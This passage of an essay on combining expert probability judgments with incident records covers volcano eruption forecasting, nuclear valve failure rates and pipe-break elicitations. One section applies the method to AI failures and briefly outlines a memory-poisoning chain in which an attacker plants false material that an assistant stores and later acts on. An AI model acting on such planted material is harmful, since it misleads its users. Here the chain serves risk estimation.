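Aspinall's slides and the summary with Wadge both put the life-critical share at 83%, which would require 62 successes instead of 61. The difference is trivial, and either figure suggests that the panel had information beyond the base rate.

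But counting how often a panel beats a baseline can overstate its skill. Suppose an event happens in one period out of ten, and a forecaster always gives it a 5% chance. In each of the nine periods without the event, her squared error is 0.0025, compared with 0.01 for a baseline forecast of 10%. In the tenth period, her error is 0.9025 and the baseline's is 0.81. She beats the baseline nine times out of ten, but her total error is 0.925 and the baseline's is 0.90, so her overall skill is slightly negative. An average skill score for all 110 forecasts would be more informative than the number that beat the baseline.

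The 110 forecasts also provide much less evidence than 110 independent forecasts would. The panel looked a year ahead but usually met every six months, so one quiet year could confirm two rounds of forecasts. Wadge, Voight and colleagues report in *An overview of the eruption of Soufrière Hills Volcano, Montserrat* that lava flowed in five phases between November 1995 and February 2010, so anyone forecasting whether the flow would stop or restart has only five stops and four restarts to learn from.

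Aspinall attributes some of the 14 life-critical misses to caution about life-threatening scenarios. Such caution makes sense on an island where an underestimate could kill people, but it distorts a ranking by expected harm. Severity is counted twice, first when the expert raises the probability of the deadliest events and again when the analyst multiplies that probability by severity.

Aspinall and Wadge compared the panel with an uninformed baseline, not with an equal-weight pool of the same experts. Their result therefore supports asking a panel, but it isn't evidence that the performance weights helped. Ten years into the eruption, the observatory still scored its staff on the questions from the first weeks, although by then it had outcomes for the events it wanted to forecast. An analyst could have used those outcomes to test the weights by comparing the Brier scores of the weighted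 and equal-weight pools.

By 2014 no event had surprised the scientists or exceeded their scenarios in size, and the volcano had killed nobody since June 1997. Several flows had travelled far enough towards populated areas that they could easily have killed people if officials had not restricted access. Aspinall and Wadge credit risk-informed measures in general, but acknowledge that few if any decisions trace directly to the committee's specific advice.

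### An event tree with priors counted in episodes

The Montserrat panel revised its probabilities by meeting again and thinking again. Warner Marzocchi, Laura Sandri and Jacopo Selva published a more mechanical method in 2008, the Bayesian event tree for eruption forecasting, in which past episodes revise the experts' numbers by formula. *Short-Term Eruption Forecasting for Crisis Decision-Support in the Auckland Volcanic Field* (2022) sets out its five nodes:

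1. Unrest: does the volcano become restless in the forecast period?
2. Magma: if so, is rising magma the cause?
3. Eruption: if so, does the magma erupt in the period?
4. Vent: if so, where does it come out?
5. Size: how large is the eruption, or of what style?

The probabilities along a path are multiplied, as in the stepwise models of cyberattacks. With invented values of 0.2 for unrest, 0.5 for magma and 0.14 for eruption, the chance of an eruption is 1.4%. If an eruption has a 30% chance of occurring in a particular vent area and a 10% chance of being large, the chance of a large eruption there is 0.042%.

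At each node, the experts give a best estimate and a prior strength. The prior strength is called the "equivalent number of data" and is counted in episodes instead of system-years. A value of 1 means the experts have little confidence in their estimate.

Take the eruption node. Suppose experts think 30% of magmatic unrest ends in eruption, and they consider that judgment worth 5 episodes. The arithmetic treats it as 1.5 eruptions in 5 imaginary episodes. The volcano's history then turns out to contain 20 real episodes, of which 2 ended in eruption. Adding the two gives

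(1.5 + 2) ÷ (5 + 20) = 0.14

In the language of probability distributions, a beta distribution with parameters 1.5 and 3.5 has become one with parameters 3.5 and 21.5, and its standard deviation has fallen from 0.19 to 0.07. The data weight is 20/25, or 80%, so the estimate has moved four fifths of the way from the experts' 0.30 to the observed 0.10. A more confident panel would have moved less:

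| Prior of 0.30 worth | Data weight after 20 episodes | Updated probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 episode | 95% | 0.11 |
| 5 episodes | 80% | 0.14 |
| 20 episodes | 50% | 0.20 |
| 60 episodes | 25% | 0.25 |

The last row has the same weights as OWASP's blend of votes and incidents. An analyst who gives experts 75% of the weight against 20 episodes is in effect claiming that their judgment is as informative as 60 episodes. If the analyst kept that weight after 2,000 episodes, the claim would rise to 6,000. Stating the prior strength in episodes makes the claim easy to question, because a volcanologist can ask whether she has learned as much from theory and other volcanoes as she would from watching 60 episodes on this one.

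Once instruments detect unrest, the first node's probability becomes 1 and monitoring data enter the next two. Experts choose the signals, such as a count of deep earthquakes, and say where abnormal begins. They also weight the signals. The program adds up the weighted anomalies to get a total, Z, and estimates the node's average probability as

1 − a × e^(−bZ)

where a sets the probability when nothing is abnormal and b sets how fast it rises. With a at 0.75 and b at 1, the middle of their usual starting ranges, the probability is 25% with no anomaly, 72% with one full anomaly and 90% with two. Past episodes of unrest at the volcano then revise a and b as well.

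In Auckland, the method was applied without any observed episodes to correct the experts' priors for a and b. The city's 1.6 million people live on a field of about 53 old vents, where nobody has ever observed volcanic unrest. The researchers chose signals and thresholds by consensus at a workshop, because they feared that too few people knew each topic for a scored elicitation to work. The tree then performed well in a test on eight imaginary eruptions, but scientists had invented those too, so the test mainly shows that the tree matches their idea of how an Auckland eruption would begin.

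The test exposed a fault in one default setting. For the vent's location, the tree gave half the weight to the prior map and half to monitoring, however strong the signals became. If 100 areas were equally likely on the prior map and earthquakes pointed with certainty to one of them, the blend would give that area 50.5% and spread the other 49.5% across areas where nothing was happening. In Auckland, this default produced evacuation zones that reached well beyond the areas with any warning signs, and *Short-Term Eruption Forecasting for Crisis Decision-Support in the Auckland Volcanic Field* concludes that the 50–50 weighting isn't useful there. Fixed weights are most harmful in an emergency, when the data improve from hour to hour.

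### Whakaari before and after December 2019

Whakaari, also called White Island, is a volcano off New Zealand's North Island that tourists used to visit. It erupted on 9 December 2019 and killed 22 people. Scientists at GNS Science, the national geological agency, had been estimating the probability of an eruption since early 2013 to decide when their own staff could safely work there (Deligne, 2019, *Whakaari/White Island likelihood of future eruption*).

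In these elicitations, at least eight members of the monitoring group each email a best guess, a minimum and a maximum to a moderator. The published range typically runs from the group's median to its 84th percentile, so the lower figure is the middle estimate, not a lower limit. The group also sets a separate alert level, which describes current activity and is not a forecast.

On 29 October 2019 the panel put the chance of an eruption reaching beyond the vent area at 0.1–0.2% a day (Miller, 2019, *Whakaari/White Island likelihood of future eruption*). The group raised the alert level on 18 November. On 2 December, a week before the disaster, the panel put the chance at 8–14% over the next four weeks, or about 0.3–0.5% a day.

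| Date of forecast | Chance of eruption in 24 hours | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 29 October 2019 | 0.1–0.2% | Miller |
| 2 December | 0.3–0.5% (converted) | GeoNet, the monitoring programme |
| 11 December | 40–60% | Miller |
| 12 December | 50–60% | Deligne |
| 16 December | 30–40% | Deligne |
| 18 December | 20–40% | Deligne |
| 20 December | 10–20% | Deligne |
| 6 January 2020 | 1–2% | Deligne |

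The panel had raised its forecast to 8–14% before the eruption, but one event can't show whether that forecast was good or bad. The volcano had erupted six times in the previous nine years, a base rate of about 5% per four weeks, so the eruption favours the panel's forecast over the base rate by less than 3 to 1. It favours a hypothetical forecast of 50% over the panel's by about 4 to 1 or more, and it would favour a forecast of 90% every month even more strongly. An analyst would need about 70 independent four-week periods, or more than five years of forecasts, to have a good chance of telling whether the true probability behind such forecasts is 10% or 20%.

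Whether anyone should have been on the island also depends on how deadly an eruption would be and what risks visitors knowingly accept, and better forecasting would not determine either. At the forecast probability of 0.3–0.5% a day, a person making a two-hour visit had a roughly 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 2,200 chance of being there during an eruption. Newstalk ZB reported that Gillian Jolly, a GNS scientist, told a court that volcanologists avoid the word "prediction", which implies knowing what will happen and when.

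The forecasts made after the disaster provide a little more evidence. No second explosive eruption followed. If the table's five December forecasts from the 11th onwards were independent and correct, the chance of five days without an eruption would be about 15% on the lower figures and 5% on the upper ones. The panel probably set its numbers too high. But tremor was extreme, and the forecasts shared one view of the volcano, so they could all be wrong for the same reason. Search teams needed the numbers within hours, so it is understandable that the scientists leaned towards caution.

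### Models that mix elicitation with monitoring records

*Automated Eruption Forecasting at Frequently Active Volcanoes Using Bayesian Networks* (2022) describes a model that New Zealand's volcanologists have since built for the volcano Ruapehu. The model takes each number from whichever source can supply it. It is a Bayesian network, which links variables such as crater lake temperature, gas output and eruption through tables of conditional probabilities, so a new reading for one changes the probabilities of the others.

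Records of eruptions, lake temperature and some lake chemistry go back to the 1950s or 1960s, so the network learns the links between them entirely from data. Other instruments have recorded at most one eruption but thousands of quiet days. For these, the data show how often a signal appears when no eruption follows, and experts estimate how often it would appear before one. Links involving hidden processes, such as rising magma, come from experts alone. Between three and nine experts answered each question, and their answers had equal weight.

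Suppose, in an invented example, that a volcano has a 5% chance of erupting in the next quarter, and records show strong tremor in 10% of quarters without an eruption. If experts think strong tremor precedes 80% of eruptions, then observing it raises the probability to 30%. If they think it precedes only 40%, the probability rises to 17%. Plentiful data from quarters without eruptions remove one source of doubt, but the result still depends heavily on how often tremor precedes eruptions, which only experts can estimate.

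The network implied 0.21 eruptions a year when tested on 2014 to 2022. The monitoring group's own elicitations implied 0.17, and the catalogue since 1950 gives 0.28. Ruapehu didn't erupt in those eight years. The chance of that is about 26% at the experts' rate, 19% at the network's and 11% at the catalogue's, so the lack of eruptions slightly supports the experts' rate over the other two.

The network's forecasts change faster than the panel's. In May 2016, when the lake was the hottest it had been in two decades, the network's probability rose more than a week before the panel's and fell back sooner. In late 2018 it ranged between 10% and 45% while the panel's stayed near 8%. The network's builders suspect that the experts stay too close to the long-run rate. That may be right, but the panel also met only every 4 or 13 weeks, while the network updated daily. No eruption followed in either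 case, so the panel's forecast was better in late 2018, and the network's faster response is an advantage only if eruptions follow it more often than not.

Relying on the record alone also has problems. *Automated Eruption Forecasting at Frequently Active Volcanoes Using Bayesian Networks* cites a machine-learning system that searched nine years of tremor data from Whakaari for warning signs. It identified four of five eruptions but raised 58 false alarms.

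### AI failures that recur often enough

Unlike a one-off survey, repeated forecasts let experts see how accurate they were and let an analyst score them on the quantity she cares about instead of on stand-in questions. The count of episodes can also correct an error shared by the whole panel, which reweighting the experts can't do. If every expert gives a probability between 0.2 and 0.4 and the truth is 0.1, any weighted average is still too high, whereas 20 observed episodes will pull the estimate down.

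An AI failure is useful for checking forecasts only if it happens often enough before the system changes too much. Ten events is a reasonable minimum, because the typical chance error in a count of ten is about a third. If a failure occurs ten times per million conversations, a service with a million conversations a month will have about ten events in a month. If a failure occurs once in ten system-years, 20 systems will take about five years to produce ten events, and developers will have replaced the models several times by then.

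By that standard, these are rough judgments about some failures in this comparison:

| Failure | What an analyst could count | Enough for repeated scoring? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False or invented answers | Errors in a weekly sample of checked answers | Yes |
| Prompt injection | Successful attacks in a monthly security test | Yes, for tests; doubtful for real attacks |
| Leaks of customer data | Leaks found by auditors | On large services |
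| Crashes of automated vehicles | Crashes per million miles | Across large fleets, if companies report mileage |
| Persistent memory poisoning | Successful test attacks | For tests only |
| Mass deaths from an AI-designed weapon | Nothing comparable | No |

An event tree would help most with memory poisoning. An attacker has to plant false material, the assistant has to store it, and the assistant later has to act on it and cause harm. Testers can repeat the storage step hundreds of times. If experts put its probability at 50% and give that estimate the weight of 10 trials, and 30 of 200 test attempts then succeed, the estimate falls to (5 + 30)/(10 + 200), or about 17%. Experts would still have to estimate the number of real attackers and the damage per successful attack, just as Auckland's volcanologists must supply numbers for a kind of unrest that nobody has seen.

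## Nuclear component failures: expert priors that give way to plant records

Reactor analysts need failure rates for thousands of valves, pumps, switches and generators. When the US government carried out its Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) in the early 1970s, plants had recorded few failures, so the study relied heavily on judgment. Analysts now estimate most of these rates from plant records. They count a valve's failures to open or close per attempt, but count leaks and movements without a command per hour, because those can happen at any time.

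### From judged ranges to counted failures

According to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Failure Data, Appendix III to Reactor Safety Study* (1975), the study team drew the early rates from figures collected from the armed forces, NASA, general industry and nuclear plants. Only 17 nuclear plants had operated for all of 1972, and they supplied 303 usable failures. To turn these into rates, the team had to estimate how many components of each kind an average plant had.

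For each kind of failure, the team plotted the figures and chose a range that covered about 90% of them. People with experience of reliability work and plant operation decided how much each figure should count. The top of a range was usually 10 to 100 times the bottom. The team treated the two ends as the 5th and 95th percentiles of a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

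The team estimated that an emergency diesel generator, once started, would fail at a rate of 0.0003 to 0.03 failures per hour. Industrial sources gave 0.0001 to 0.001. The middle of the team's range, 0.003, was three times the highest industrial figure, so the team must have relied heavily on other evidence or its own judgment. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission noted that readers could treat such distributions as Bayesian priors.

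The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events*, published in 2007 as NUREG/CR-6928, estimated rates mainly from plant data for 1998 to 2002. Idaho National Laboratory's *Industry Average Parameter Estimates* reports that performance had generally improved since the 1980s and early 1990s, so older rates no longer described the plants well.

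The third update, *Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events* (Ma, Wierman and Kvarfordt, 2021), mostly uses data from 2006 to 2020. Earlier updates used data starting in 1998, but this one dropped the first eight years to reflect recent performance. For relief valves, it also excluded test results and used only real demands, which better represent how the valves perform in place. In both cases, the analysts preferred a smaller, more relevant record.

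### The updating rule

For their methods, Ma and colleagues refer to NUREG/CR-6823, the commission's handbook on estimating such quantities. The central calculation is short. If failures occur independently at a constant rate λ, the probability of n failures in exposure T follows the Poisson distribution:

P(n | λ) = (λT)ⁿ e^(−λT) ÷ n!

The usual prior for λ is a gamma distribution with parameters α and β. Its density is proportional to λ^(α−1) e^(−βλ), and its mean is α/β. Multiplying the prior by the Poisson probability, and dropping everything that doesn't contain λ, gives

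λ^(α+n−1) e^(−(β+T)λ)

This is another gamma distribution, with α + n in place of α and β + T in place of β. The posterior mean is therefore

(α + n) ÷ (β + T)

The prior has the same effect as α imaginary failures in β units of imaginary exposure. The posterior mean is also a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed rate:

(α + n)/(β + T) = [β/(β + T)] × (α/β) + [T/(β + T)] × (n/T)

The data weight, T/(T + β), reaches one half when T equals β, and beyond that point the record counts for more than the experts' estimate. The invented panel of three experts estimated 0.1 incidents per system-year with a prior strength of 100 system-years, so its prior is Gamma(10, 100). One incident in 50 system-years changes the estimate to 11/150, or about 0.073, with a data weight of one third. After 100 system-years, the record and the prior would count equally, regardless of how many incidents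 had occurred.

One entry in the 2020 update covers motor-operated valves that open or close without a command. Ma and colleagues start from the Jeffreys prior, a standard choice for analysts who don't want to put in an opinion. For a rate, this prior is Gamma(0.5, 0), equivalent to half a failure and no exposure. The record shows 41 failures in 1.63 billion valve-hours, so the posterior is Gamma(41.5, 1.63 billion), with a mean of 25 failures per billion hours and a 90% interval of 19 to 32. To count as much as that record, an expert prior would need a β (the exposure parameter) equal to about 187,000 years of watching one valve, which is more than any expert's judgment is worth.

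### What zero failures do

With no failures, the posterior mean is α/(β + T), which is the prior mean multiplied by β/(β + T). The panel's estimate of 0.1 falls to 0.091 after 10 system-years without an incident, 0.05 after 100 and 0.009 after 1,000, but it never reaches zero.

How far the estimate falls depends on the strength of the prior. If another panel also estimates 0.1 but its prior is worth only 5 system-years, 50 system-years without an incident cut its estimate to 0.009. The same record cuts the estimate with the stronger prior only to 0.067. Two AI failure modes could therefore have the same expert estimate and the same clean record, yet the estimates used to rank them could differ sevenfold because their priors used different values of β.

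The Jeffreys prior has a different problem. When exposure is short, it can make components with no failures appear worse than average. The 2020 update lists 50 air-operated valves in instrument-air systems, which supply compressed air to a plant's controls. None of these valves moved without a command in 6.2 million valve-hours. The prior adds half a failure to that count of zero, which gives an estimated rate of 80 failures per billion hours. The mean for air-operated valves in general, which had 61 such failures in 1.11 billion hours, is 58 per billion hours.

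At the general rate, those 50 valves would have had about a third of a failure between them, so the half failure in the prior swamps the evidence. A better prior is the distribution for air-operated valves in general, Gamma(0.859, 14.7 million), which brings the estimate down to 41 per billion hours. (The 50 valves are part of the general record too, but they supply less than 1% of its hours.)

Ranking AI failures with Jeffreys priors would tend to make the least-used systems look the most failure-prone. A failure mode with no incidents in 10 system-years would get a rate of 0.05 per system-year, while one with 100 incidents in 5,000 system-years would get 0.02.

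### Turning an expert's range into a prior strength

Experts rarely state β directly. An analyst can instead ask them for a 5th and a 95th percentile and find the gamma distribution that fits both. The ratio of the two percentiles determines α, and either percentile then determines β.

The table does this for the diesel generator, using the 1975 range and two narrower, invented ranges with about the same middle. It then updates each prior with an invented record of one failure in 2,000 running hours, an observed rate of 0.0005 per hour.

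| 90% range (failures per hour) | α | β (hours) | Prior mean | Data weight | Posterior mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0003–0.03 | 0.84 | 89 | 0.0094 | 96% | 0.0009 |
| 0.001–0.01 | 2.44 | 544 | 0.0045 | 79% | 0.0014 |
| 0.002–0.005 | 13.3 | 3,960 | 0.0034 | 34% | 0.0024 |

The 1975 range carries only as much weight as 89 hours of running, so almost any real record would outweigh it. The narrowest range carries as much weight as 3,960 hours. If the expert who gave it is wrong, the generator has to run more than 40 times as long before its record matches the weight of her estimate.

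For a gamma distribution, β equals the mean divided by the variance, so halving the width of a range roughly quadruples β. Overconfidence can therefore make a prior much too strong, and about three quarters of the experts on Cooke's panels failed the test of statistical accuracy. If calibration questions show that an expert's 90% ranges contain the truth only half the time, and her errors follow a bell curve, her ranges should be about 2.4 times as wide. A prior fitted to the original ranges is then about six times too strong. The analyst should widen the ranges before fitting the prior. Otherwise, incident data that should outweigh the prior after 100 system-years will take about 600 to do so.

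A failure can rank higher by expected harm simply because the experts know less about it. Their range is then wider and includes some very high rates, which raise the mean. The prior mean in the first row is nearly three times the mean in the last, although the middles of the two ranges are almost the same. The arithmetic is correct, since those high rates might be the true ones, but readers of the ranking should know when a risk is near the top because of the experts' uncertainty.

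An analyst who trusts the experts' average but not their ranges can use a constrained noninformative prior. For a rate, this prior sets α to 0.5 and β to 0.5 divided by the experts' mean. A mean of 0.1 per system-year then has a strength of 5 system-years, and observing one incident in 50 system-years gives an estimate of 0.027 per system-year instead of 0.073. The drawback is that a well-calibrated panel gets no more strength than a poorly calibrated one.

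Earlier reactor estimates used a simplified version of this prior to describe the industry average, so that a plant's own data could quickly outweigh it. Ma and colleagues write that the commission stopped doing this because its own risk models were the main users of the figures, and such wide distributions made the calculated core damage frequency too uncertain. For the motor-operated valves, both methods give a mean of 25 unwanted movements per billion hours, but the interval would be about 0.1 to 98 with the earlier method, compared with 19 to 32 with the current one.

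The narrow interval better describes the average valve in the industry, but it is a poor prior for a single plant, which may be much better or worse than average.

### Priors estimated from many plants

Analysts can use records from other plants to set the strength of the prior for one plant. In empirical Bayes, they assume that each plant has its own failure rate, drawn from a common gamma distribution, and find the α and β that make the plants' failure counts most probable. The fitted distribution serves as the prior for each plant, and it is stronger when the plants' rates differ less.

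The idea carries over directly to companies that run AI systems. Suppose ten companies each have 100 system-years of exposure and average 10 incidents of some kind. If they all had the same rate, the variance of their counts would be about 10. If the rates differ, the variance is

μ + μ²/α

where μ is the average count. This is the negative-binomial formula from the OWASP analysis, with α in place of k. A variance of 15 gives an α of 20, and dividing by the average rate of 0.1 gives a β of 200 system-years. A variance of 60 gives an α of 2 and a β of only 20. So if the companies are alike, an eleventh company can rely on their experience for a long time. If they differ widely, its own record should take over after 20 system-years, even though the other ten have 1,000 between them.

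US plants recorded 167 failures of air-operated valves to control flow in 1.11 billion valve-hours. Ma and colleagues fitted a Gamma(1.26, 7.17 million) distribution to the failure rates across plants. As a prior for one plant, this distribution counts as much as 7.17 million valve-hours of data, less than a hundredth of the industry total. A plant with 90 of these valves logs about 790,000 valve-hours a year, so its own record outweighs the prior after about nine years.

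Suppose that plant has four failures in its first five years. Its observed rate is about 1,000 per billion hours, against an industry mean of about 175. With the fitted prior, the estimate rises to 473. If the analyst had used every plant's pooled data as the prior, the estimate would be 154, so a plant with a real maintenance problem would look slightly better than average.

Empirical Bayes treats the fitted α and β as exact, which is risky when there are few plants. A hierarchical model gives α and β their own priors, so uncertainty about them carries through to each plant's rate. Ma and colleagues use a simpler method, the Kass-Steffey correction, which widens the range for each plant's rate to allow for that uncertainty.

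The method sometimes finds no solution, or gives a distribution so wide that its mean is more than 10,000 times its 5th percentile. The update then uses the Jeffreys prior with data pooled from all the plants. This is sensible if a cluster of failures at one plant has distorted the fit, but if the plants really do differ that much, the resulting distribution is too narrow.

Some failures are too rare to estimate directly, even from a billion hours of records. In the 2020 update, the rate of large internal leaks is 2% of the rate of small ones, for both air-operated and motor-operated valves. The ratio apparently comes from the 2007 report. AI analysts could do the same with leaks of customer data by counting the small ones and separately estimating what share become large. This would give them more incidents to count, but the accuracy of the result would still depend on the estimated share.

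### When the count contradicts the prior

The updating formula gives an answer even when the prior and the record are hard to reconcile. O'Reilly's *Appendix B Generic Failure Data*, part of a reliability textbook, repeats a caution from Ma and colleagues that analysts should check that the industry distributions are consistent with a plant's data before using them as priors for that plant.

The check is to calculate how probable the observed count was under the prior. Averaging the Poisson probability over a gamma prior gives a negative-binomial distribution:

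P(n) = [Γ(α + n) ÷ (Γ(α) n!)] × [β/(β + T)]^α × [T/(β + T)]ⁿ

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For the panel's Gamma(10, 100) prior and 50 system-years, the probability is 1.7% for no incidents and 5.8% for one. The probability of at most one incident is therefore 7.5%, so such a count would be unusual but not very surprising. The next table shows longer records with the same observed rate of 0.02.

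| Incidents and exposure | Count expected under the prior | Probability of a count this low | Data weight | Posterior mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 50 system-years | 5 | 7.5% | 33% | 0.073 |
| 4 in 200 system-years | 20 | 0.4% | 67% | 0.047 |
| 100 in 5,000 system-years | 500 | 0.007% | 98% | 0.022 |

Conflict between the prior and the record matters most when the record is of intermediate length. After 200 system-years there is good reason to doubt the panel, yet its prior still more than doubles the estimate, from 0.02 to 0.047. In the first row the prior has a lot of influence, but the record is too short to discredit it. The conflict is worst in the last row, where it barely affects the estimate because the record has nearly all the weight.

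The choice of prior also affects what counts as a conflict between the prior and a plant's record. For the plant with four valve failures in five years, the chance of four or more is about 1 in 40 under the prior fitted across plants. In an industry with dozens of plants, one or two should have that many failures by luck. Under the pooled prior the chance is about 1 in 300, mostly because that prior doesn't allow for differences between plants.

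When the expert prior and the incident record conflict, the best response is to go back to the experts and the data and look for a cause. The experts may have pictured an older version of the system or counted near misses that the record leaves out. A low count may also mean that many incidents went unreported, in which case the prior may be fine. An analyst who finds such a mistake can justifiably correct it, because the reason for the change doesn't depend on the count.

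If nobody finds a mistake, the analyst can weaken the prior. Replacing Gamma(10, 100) with the constrained noninformative Gamma(0.5, 5) lowers the middle estimate in the table from 0.047 to 0.022. But this uses the data twice, once to choose the prior and again to update it. It also makes the estimates more sensitive to chance. If an analyst checks twenty failure modes and weakens every prior whose count had less than a 5% probability, about one prior will fail the check by chance even if all twenty are right. Its estimate will then move towards a count that was unusually high or low by chance. Empirical Bayes also uses each plant's data twice, but one plant among dozens has little effect on the fitted prior.

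A mixture prior avoids the objection because the analyst decides in advance how much to doubt the experts. She might give 90% of the weight to the panel's Gamma(10, 100) and 10% to a weaker prior, Gamma(0.5, 5). Each prior's weight then changes according to how well it predicted the count. After four incidents in 200 system-years, the weaker prior's weight has grown from 10% to 64%, and the combined estimate is 0.031. If the count had been close to the 20 that the panel expected, the panel's prior would have kept nearly all the weight.

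A heavy-tailed prior, such as the lognormal used in 1975, also shifts more easily in response to data, but only upward. Its upper tail is thicker than that of a gamma distribution with similar percentiles, so a surprisingly high count moves the estimate further. Its lower tail is thinner, so the estimate stays near the experts' view for longer when failures turn out to be much rarer than they expected.

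## Pipe breaks and core damage: nuclear events too rare for the record to settle

Plant records outweigh expert priors for valves because valves fail fairly often, but large reactor pipes rarely break. By the end of 2006, US reactors had run for about 3,000 reactor-years without a medium or large loss-of-coolant accident, in which a break drains the water that cools the core. That record is only 1.3 times as likely if the true rate is one break per 100,000 reactor-years as it is if the rate is one per 10,000, so it hardly helps an analyst choose between the two.

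### Twelve experts on pipes that had not broken

US rules require a reactor's emergency cooling to cope with a sudden, complete break of its largest cooling pipe. Engineers widely regard such a break as extremely unlikely, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wanted rules that reflected how often breaks of each size happen. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was little help in estimating this. According to a later NRC account, reactors had then run for fewer than 200 years in total, so the study took its pipe-break rates mainly from oil and gas pipelines.

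The NRC convened twelve experts from industry, consultancies, US national laboratories, and safety organisations in Sweden and Germany for *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process* (NUREG-1829, 2008). A few of them first estimated failure rates for well-defined base cases, using records of cracks and leaks or models of how cracks grow. Each expert then chose a base case as a starting point and estimated how many times more or less likely other parts were to fail, giving a middle value and a 90% range. As an invented example, suppose a base-case pipe breaks twice in a million years. If an expert thinks another set of pipes is five times as likely to break because it has more welds, the estimate for that set is 10 breaks in a million years.

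Cracks and leaks are far more common than breaks, so they are a good starting point for estimating how often pipes break, just as small valve leaks were for large ones. But someone still has to estimate what share of them would become breaks. That share depends on the pipe, the kind of damage and the size of the crack, and the NRC warns that it is more uncertain for larger pipes.

The choice of starting point may have greatly affected the estimates. An earlier pilot panel of NRC staff started from the rates in a 1999 study. The full panel's estimate was about 30 times the pilot's for medium breaks in one of the two main reactor types after 60 years of operation. The NRC attributes the difference to the full panel's more thorough look at corrosion cracking, but low starting rates could also have held down the pilot's estimates.

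### Correcting for overconfidence

Experts' 90% ranges typically contain the true value only 30% to 70% of the time, according to research cited by the NRC. The agency therefore tried treating every expert's 90% range as a 50% range and widening it to match. For breaks of 3 inches or more in pressurised-water reactors, this raised six of nine experts' mean rates above 1 in 1,000 years, far higher than the operating record or the base cases supported.

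The NRC settled on a milder correction. It calculated each expert's error factor, the ratio of the 95th percentile to the median, and took the geometric mean of these factors across the panel. It then raised any smaller factor to that mean. If three experts had error factors of 4, 10 and 25, the geometric mean would be 10 and only the first expert's range would widen. The agency did the same for the lower end of the ranges. The correction at most doubled the panel's mean rates.

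This method compares the experts with one another, not with known answers, so it would not correct a panel whose members were all equally overconfident. The NRC could reject the stronger correction for small breaks because it contradicted the record, but no record can show which correction is better for the largest breaks.

The experts also gave no estimates beyond the 95th percentile, the part of the distribution that can matter most for expected harm, so the NRC had to assume its shape to calculate the means. When an expert's error factor was below 20, the plausible shapes gave means within 30% of each other. At an error factor of 1,000, which a few answers about the largest breaks reached, the means differed by a factor of 28. An analyst who ranks risks by expected harm should check how much of each mean comes from the assumed tail.

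### Two averages, two rankings

The table shows the panel's mean rates after the overconfidence correction, in breaks per million calendar years for one reactor. Pressurised-water reactors (PWRs) keep the cooling water under enough pressure to stop it boiling, while boiling-water reactors (BWRs) let it boil. The geometric columns show the geometric mean of the experts' rates, and the arithmetic columns show the ordinary average.

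| Break larger than | PWR, geometric | PWR, arithmetic | BWR, geometric | BWR, arithmetic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ½ inch | 7,300 | 10,000 | 650 | 1,400 |
| 1⅝ inches (PWR) or 1⅞ (BWR) | 640 | 3,000 | 130 | 410 |
| 3 inches (PWR) or 3¼ (BWR) | 16 | 73 | 29 | 340 |
| 7 inches | 1.6 | 9.4 | 7.3 | 260 |
| 14 inches (PWR) or 18 (BWR) | 0.20 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| 31 inches (PWR) or 41 (BWR) | 0.029 | 1.5 | 0.0063 | 0.056 |

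The choice of average can reverse a ranking. With geometric means, a 3-inch break in a PWR is about twice as likely as a 7-inch break in a BWR, but with arithmetic means the BWR break is more than three times as likely.

One expert accounts for most of the change. This panelist thought that corrosion cracks in a boiling water reactor's large recirculation pipes would lead directly to a large break, and so gave nearly the same rate for medium and large breaks. For 7-inch breaks, this expert's estimate was about a hundred times the others'. If seven experts estimate 5 breaks per million years and an eighth estimates 2,000, the arithmetic mean is 254 and the geometric mean is 11.

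The NRC used geometric means for its summary figures because they were close to the panel's median and no single expert dominated them. The agency also took geometric means of the experts' percentiles. This is the same as averaging quantiles on a logarithmic scale, so disagreement between the experts doesn't widen the combined uncertainty range.

For a ranking by expected harm, the arithmetic mean is a better choice than the geometric mean. If each of the eight invented experts is equally likely to be right, the expected rate is 254, even if nobody else agrees with the eighth expert. But that figure rests almost entirely on one person's theory of how cracks behave, and testing the theory would be more useful than arguing about which average to use. The operating record can't test it, because a record with no breaks is likely at either rate. BWRs had run for about 1,280 calendar years without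 a 7-inch break, and the chance of that is 99% at the geometric rate and 72% at the arithmetic rate.

### The one size with a record

Only the smallest breaks had happened often enough to compare with the panel's estimates. Nine had occurred in PWRs, eight of them ruptures of the thin tubes in steam generators. The NRC had calculated a base rate of 3,500 tube ruptures per million years from the record and given it to the experts. The panel's own estimate was 3,700, so the experts evidently saw little reason to change the base rate.

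The ninth event, a failed instrument-line fitting at the Oconee plant in 1991, implies a rate of 400 per million years for small breaks other than tube ruptures. The panel estimated 1,900. The NRC calls the difference statistically insignificant, but only barely, since the chance of seeing one event or none at the panel's rate was about 5%. The experts gave a higher estimate because they believed that a recently recognised form of corrosion cracking had raised the rate above its historical average, in which case the older years of the record couldn't disprove their estimate.

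The count also depends on the threshold. A leak had to exceed 100 gallons a minute to qualify. A pipe at the Catawba plant leaked about 80 gallons a minute in 1986, and including it would double the observed rate.

For BWRs, which had had no small breaks, the NRC's estimate from experience was 550 per million years, close to the panel's 650. The match supports the panel's figure less than it seems to, because the NRC's estimate depended on which probability the agency chose. With no breaks to count, it used the rate that would give a 50% chance of seeing none. Choosing a 5% chance instead would have raised the estimate to about 2,300.

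### How the regulator used the spread

The NRC declined to recommend one set of rates for every purpose. It then proposed a rule, *Risk-Informed Changes to Loss-of-Coolant Accident Technical Requirements* (2009), that would divide pipe breaks at a "transition break size". Plants would analyse smaller breaks as strictly as before. They could use less cautious assumptions for larger ones, but would still have to cope with a complete break of the largest pipe.

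The agency looked for the break size with a rate of 1 in 100,000 years, using the experts' 95th percentiles to be cautious. For PWRs, the geometric method gave about 6 inches and the arithmetic method about 10. For BWRs, they gave about 13 and 20 inches. The two methods' rates differ severalfold, but their break sizes differ by less than a factor of two because the rate drops steeply as breaks get larger.

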